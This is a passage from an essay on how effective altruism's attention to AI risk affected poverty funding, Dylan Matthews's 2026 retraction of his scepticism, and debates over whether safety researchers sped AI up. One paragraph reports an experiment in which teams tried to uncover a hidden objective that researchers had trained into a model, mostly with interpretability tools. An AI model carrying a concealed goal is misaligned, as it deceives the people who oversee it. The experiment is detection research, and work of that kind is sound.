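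The involvement soon grew. In August 2015, GiveWell published its overview of AI risk. Its staff had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk and found most of them unconvincing. A year later, Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who led Open Philanthropy, explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) why he had come to take AI risk seriously. He had once assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring it. As he got to know the field, he concluded that there were no such experts, because no academic discipline covered the problem.

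Karnofsky had also changed his mind about feedback, Kaufman's main reason for preferring work on global poverty. He used to be pessimistic about any project where people couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust. He still thought feedback was a strong reason to prefer GiveWell's charities, and that many effective altruists gave it too little weight. But the history of philanthropy had persuaded him that people sometimes do a great deal of good through reasoning alone. He described his changes of mind as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI.

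The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its recent spending looks like this:

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | GiveWell's recommendations | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $100 million | roughly $670 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $100 million | over $1 billion |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | $1 billion allocated | about $2 billion expected |

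The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The rough total for 2024 is inferred from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Alexander Berger reported that total giving had risen by over 50% to more than $1 billion. The expected total for 2026 comes from Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). That total is less than the sum of the year's plans for AI, GiveWell and biosecurity, so either it is too low or some of the money will go out later.

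Between 2024 and 2025, AI's share of the total rose from about 25% to about 35%. The share for GiveWell's recommendations fell from about 15% to 10%, although the annual commitment stayed the same. But Coefficient Giving also funds poverty work that GiveWell doesn't recommend. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants from the whole Global Health & Wellbeing side of the organization. Some of this went to chicken welfare and Californian housing reform, so poverty's share was between 10% and about 40%.

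The causes do compete for money. Berger, who was sceptical of the AI work at first, wrote that the organization still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". That supports Matthews, but we can't tell from it how much poverty charities would have received if nobody at Open Philanthropy had cared about AI.

### Did poverty charities get fewer dollars?

GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2024* shows that GiveWell raised less in 2023 and 2024 than in the two years before, because Open Philanthropy had given more in those earlier years. GiveWell's staff didn't expect Open Philanthropy's support to continue past 2025. This is the best evidence that work on global poverty lost funding in absolute terms for a while, but AI may not have been the cause. When Coefficient Giving renewed its support, one reason was a new estimate that GiveWell's programmes were about as cost-effective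 as Coefficient Giving's other global health grants. That suggests GiveWell had been competing for funding with other global health work, such as vaccine research, at least as much as with AI safety.

GiveWell's funding grew over the longer run. It raised $616 million in 2025, more than in any previous year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). About $516 million came from donors other than Coefficient Giving, up from about $307 million the year before. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities, roughly fifteen times the 2014 figure, though it has since changed how it counts. Its staff expect the 2025 grants to save about 86,000 lives. It is hard to see in these figures any sign that AI drew donors away from GiveWell, though a movement that had never taken up AI might have raised even more.

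Global health did lose a lot of funding in 2025, but that was because governments cut foreign aid. GiveWell approved $53 million in grants to deal with the most urgent effects.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a "one-off surge". Staff made the increase mainly because they expected much more money for global health in future, both from Moskovitz and Tuna and from new donors. It made sense to save lives while that was still relatively cheap, and to help charities grow before the money arrived.

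The secondary reason was that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less charity. Money for global health would then do more good now than later. So in this case, taking AI seriously led a funder to spend more on poverty, at least in the short run.

In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which $212 million was its own. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organization called Resolution. By then some people were complaining about crowding out in the other direction. On the movement's forum, Eric Dalva called the extra money for GiveWell a bad decision because he assumed it would come at the expense of other causes.

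### Money from Anthropic

Money from AI may also end up funding a good deal of poverty work. Several of the people who worried about AI early on became rich by building it, and some of them plan to give most of that wealth away. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a scientific adviser to GiveWell's staff when they wrote their 2015 overview of AI risk. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders (seven, according to Fortune, 2026) had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had also pledged shares.

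The pledge specifies an amount but not a cause. Amodei did praise the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, for saving tens of millions of lives in the developing world, so it's reasonable to expect some of the money to go there. Smith reports that Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year and, purely for illustration, a tenth of the spending went to global health, global health would receive $3.7 billion a year, almost nine times what GiveWell directed in 2025. Asked how much Coefficient Giving might handle, Berger said that they had "basically no idea".

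In Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), his colleagues also caution that the forecast depends on the future value of some very volatile assets, how much of that value goes to charity soon, and how much of the charitable money goes to global health. They think the eventual amount is as likely to be far above their expectations as to be low or zero.

If the money arrives, poverty charities could gain far more from the movement's interest in AI than they lost to it. That would be very good, but it wouldn't show that Matthews misjudged the trade-off in 2015. The people he met at Google were arguing that AI safety might prevent extinction, not that it would raise money for poverty charities.

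## Self-interest, backfire and Matthews's 2026 retraction

Matthews also thought that computer scientists had a motive to believe in AI safety as a cause, and that their research might bring the danger closer. In his April 2026 essay, he took back much of his scepticism about AI but mentioned neither complaint.

### Computer scientists and computer science

Matthews wrote in Vox that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He seems to be arguing that people tend to believe flattering things about their own work, so we should be less persuaded when people who work with computers hold a belief that flatters them.

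To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you initially give a claim a 10% chance of being true. A group with no stake in it would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Their endorsement should raise your estimate to 50%. A group with a stake would also endorse it 90% of the time if it were true, but 60% of the time if it were false. Their endorsement should raise your estimate to only about 14%.

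Bias weakens testimony, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true than it was before anyone spoke, so the reasoning still needs checking. A commenter under Robert Wiblin's *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* wrote that when experts say the fate of the world depends on their field, they aren't necessarily wrong, but their saying so isn't strong evidence that they are right.

Ryan Carey complained in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that critics would dismiss people worried about AI as uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. He thought the group was a healthy mixture of computer scientists and others, and gave three examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and switched to making it safe. Nick Bostrom started as a philosopher and avoided science fiction so that it wouldn't bias him. Stuart Russell was already an AI professor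 when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky had a point.

Russell is the most useful of these examples, because he had the expertise and little obvious reason to want his own field to look dangerous. But Carey picked three leaders, while Matthews was describing the crowd at a conference, who may have believed the argument for worse reasons than the people who first made it.

Wiblin also disputed Matthews's account of who the early believers were. He wrote that they were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been relatively resistant. He was studying genetics and economics when he began to worry. He said most of the early believers felt helpless, because there was no clear solution and they didn't think they were qualified to look for one. Almost everyone he knew in the field had first expected to do a lot of good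 in some other cause. A commenter added that the money in computer science was in companies, so a programmer looking for a flattering belief would have chosen earning to give.

Then he asked what we should think if chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were worried instead. They would have no professional stake, but they would also know less, and he expected almost everyone to find them less convincing. He argued that someone who discounts the experts for bias and everyone else for ignorance has made their view "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement". This is a little too strong, because such a person could still respond to arguments. But Matthews had spent only a paragraph on the arguments about AI itself. He did know them. Another commenter pointed out that Matthews had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and interviewed Bostrom about it in 2014.

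Matthews also blamed the movement's demographics. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that someone could use the same objection against animal welfare, which Matthews cared about, by telling effective altruists to stop talking about chickens if they wanted to attract anyone besides white men. This answers the demographic point well but not the charge of self-interest, since few animal advocates work in the chicken industry. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff accepted that the movement could be more diverse and said they had a full-time employee working on inclusivity.

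Homogeneous groups do miss things. On whether AI would matter, though, it was mostly people outside the group who missed it.

### The motive in 2026

The charge of self-interest is stronger than when Matthews made it in 2015, because working on AI now makes some people extremely rich, including several who worried about AI early on.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputed the claim that AI companies warn of extinction to boost their stock. Some people say the warnings make the product sound powerful, some that they distract from problems like plagiarism, and others that the companies want regulations only they can meet. Alexander answered that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something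 similarly permanent and severe. He also pointed out that the company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies.

This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. But someone can sincerely fear AI, start a company to make it safer, and then find it very hard to believe that the company should stop. Williams (2026) comes closer to this concern in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies. What the leaders said before they had companies can't settle whether that charge is right, because the conflict of interest came later.

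By then the movement's motives were an issue in national politics. According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration said the attacks distracted from growing public concern about AI. Some people now accuse the movement of being too close to the AI industry, while others accuse it of talking the technology down.

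### Could safety research make things worse?

Matthews also complained that AI safety people seemed to be proposing more AI research, which might hasten the catastrophe. Carey replied that their main aim for years had been to make safety technology advance faster than raw intelligence. Russell, for instance, had recently advocated more work on having machines learn people's goals from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Other safety work, such as rallying researchers, briefing politicians and forecasting the technology, involved no AI research. Carey thought it would be odd if all of these efforts raised the risk.

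It would be odd, but that is a low bar, because the efforts could do harm overall if one of them backfired badly enough. Policy work isn't obviously safe either. Someone quoted in *Quotes*, a forum collection of remarks on backfire risks in AI safety, says that most policies shift power either towards or away from the centre, so any of them has a high chance of being a mistake. Even technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) affects policy by changing how solvable the problem looks. In AI, some coalition is usually trying to do the exact opposite of what you want, which makes it easy to turn people against you.

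Carey also assumed that people could tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. This was reasonable in 2015, because much of the safety work was mathematics with no commercial use. It became much less reasonable once safety researchers started working on the same systems that companies wanted to sell.

### What Matthews took back

Matthews posted *The AI people have been right a lot* on the movement's forum on 15 April 2026. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly, matter enormously and reshape people's lives. He said the people he had met at Google had been right to be open to that possibility.

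Matthews said his error "was not failing to adopt the exact assessment of AI's dangers" that those people held, or their view of where it ranked as a cause. They disagreed with one another about both, and still do. He also didn't withdraw his argument about tiny probabilities, or his complaint that too much effort went into growing the movement.

He blamed two habits of thought. One was waiting for mainstream institutions to take AI seriously. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be putting out joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of that was happening. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had believed, or have less reason to try. Even most computer scientists didn't expect deep learning to scale as far as it has. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy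 had given up much the same assumption about experts ten years earlier.

The other was a distaste for anything resembling "futurism". Matthews saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He could think about self-driving cars, since companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI didn't exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for worrying about AI had to rest largely on abstract reasoning. He still thinks such reasoning often fails, citing the bad predictions of the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, but he says it worked "shockingly well" here.

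Three people he met that weekend illustrate what he missed:

- Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network are doing. He later co-founded Anthropic.
- Amanda Askell was working on a philosophy PhD. She is now responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.
- Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. He founded Redwood Research, which does technical safety work outside the big companies.

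Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working on AI safety full-time in 2015. All three made what Matthews calls a "really heavy personal bet" on AI, and the bet succeeded.

These examples are weaker evidence about the community than they seem. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and people who became important are easier to remember. Someone who made the same bet and didn't succeed wouldn't be in the essay.

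The forecasts he cites are better evidence because they predate the results. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted AI developments in 2025, and they mostly erred by underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on track for $650–700 billion. Matthews chose these forecasters after seeing the results, so the sample is still biased in the community's favor. Where the forecasters were wrong, they mostly underestimated AI, as he had in 2015, but they came much closer than he did.

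It would be hard to argue that Matthews conceded too much about AI's progress. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) wrote that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

Matthews now trusts the people who saw this coming "much, much more", though in practice the change is fairly modest. He responds to predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year with extreme scepticism, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

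Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* page shows that he joined the organization in December 2025, four months before the essay, to work on grants for abundance and economic growth. His new employer is also a major funder of AI safety, though that isn't his job. Anyone who accepted his argument about the self-interest of computer science majors has the same reason to discount his retraction, but only a little, because he mentions the job in the essay and most of his evidence is easy to check.

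### Being right and being useful

One sceptic on the forum accepted that the AI safety community had been right about progress, which he called a huge update for him, but doubted that it had changed anything. He argued that films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and that the Pope and the UN might have issued the same warnings without an AI safety movement. MIRI had existed for 25 years and Redwood for five, and as an outsider he couldn't name a breakthrough from either. He also argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, since customers don't want a black box. If he is right, effective altruism might have done more good by sticking to bed nets and hen welfare.

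Other readers replied with examples. In one experiment, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and those allowed to use interpretability tools did so. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The sceptic thought this was artificial, like killing cancer cells in a petri dish. That is a fair worry about how well the result will carry over to real systems, but the experiment is still evidence that the tools can do something. It doesn't show that companies needed the movement to develop them.

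Another reader listed better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and programmes that train researchers. Many of these relied on people who accepted less pay or prestige because they were worried about AI. Even if someone else would eventually have done the work, having it done earlier is worth something. A third reader objected that these were all intermediate steps, and the sceptic had asked whether such steps reduce the danger. The reply was that AI hadn't yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

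That is a reasonable excuse for the lack of proof, but it is also the problem Jeff Kaufman raised at the 2015 conference, when he said researchers couldn't tell whether they were making progress. They get more feedback now because they can test their methods on real models, but they still can't observe how much their work has reduced the chance of extinction.

### Did worried people speed AI up?

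A harsher response to Matthews accepts that the movement made a difference but says it was a harmful one. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj compares AI safety to research on dangerous viruses, where scientists can be right about the threat and still cause an outbreak.

The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped to invent. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano and Amodei meant it as a way to align AI with what people want, but it also turned models that only continued text into helpful assistants that could be sold as products.

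According to henryaj, a small group of effective altruists worked out early that language models improve predictably as they grow, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. He cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of Amodei's time at OpenAI, when Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them for the next language model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up more gradually.

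Finally, Amodei left to start Anthropic, which later built some of the world's most capable models. The 2025 forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* similarly argues that the company's early researchers repeatedly sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so.

henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Hao's account does suggest that Amodei made a difference at OpenAI, since his colleagues would have moved more slowly. But it can't tell us whether another company would have scaled up a year later, or five years later. Commercial demand for a useful assistant was always going to be large, so training from human feedback looks like something that others would have found. The early push for scale seems harder to explain away.

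A defender of safety researchers argues that one more researcher adds proportionally far more to safety than to AI's progress, because the world invests over $600 billion a year in AI and less than $0.2 billion in making it safe. His safety figure is too low, since Coefficient Giving alone spent more than that in 2025, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion much. The argument is reassuring for someone entering the field today, but it applies less to the handful of people who were deciding how to use a supercomputer when few others wanted to.

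Two of Matthews's three success stories, Olah and Askell, work at Anthropic. If the company has made AI safer, their careers show how much good those early bets did. But if it has mostly intensified the race, their careers are evidence against the movement, and Matthews's fear of backfire was better founded than his critics thought in 2015.

By late 2026 the argument was about whether safety-minded companies should keep developing AI. Alexander opposed SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a strategy in which people at AI companies would quit and warn the public. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. But Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

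Alexander wanted to keep another option open in case a global pause fails. As Buterin summarizes it, the careful companies would race ahead, pause at the critical moment, and use their lead to make one AI safe. Buterin objects that every side in a race thinks it is the good one, so this rule makes the world worse when everyone follows it. The plan also needs a long lead, but henryaj reports that a Chinese lab has released an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's at a fraction of the price.

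Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle option in which one company would stop developing more capable models and move its staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals didn't follow, the company would resume, having lost some of its lead finding that out.
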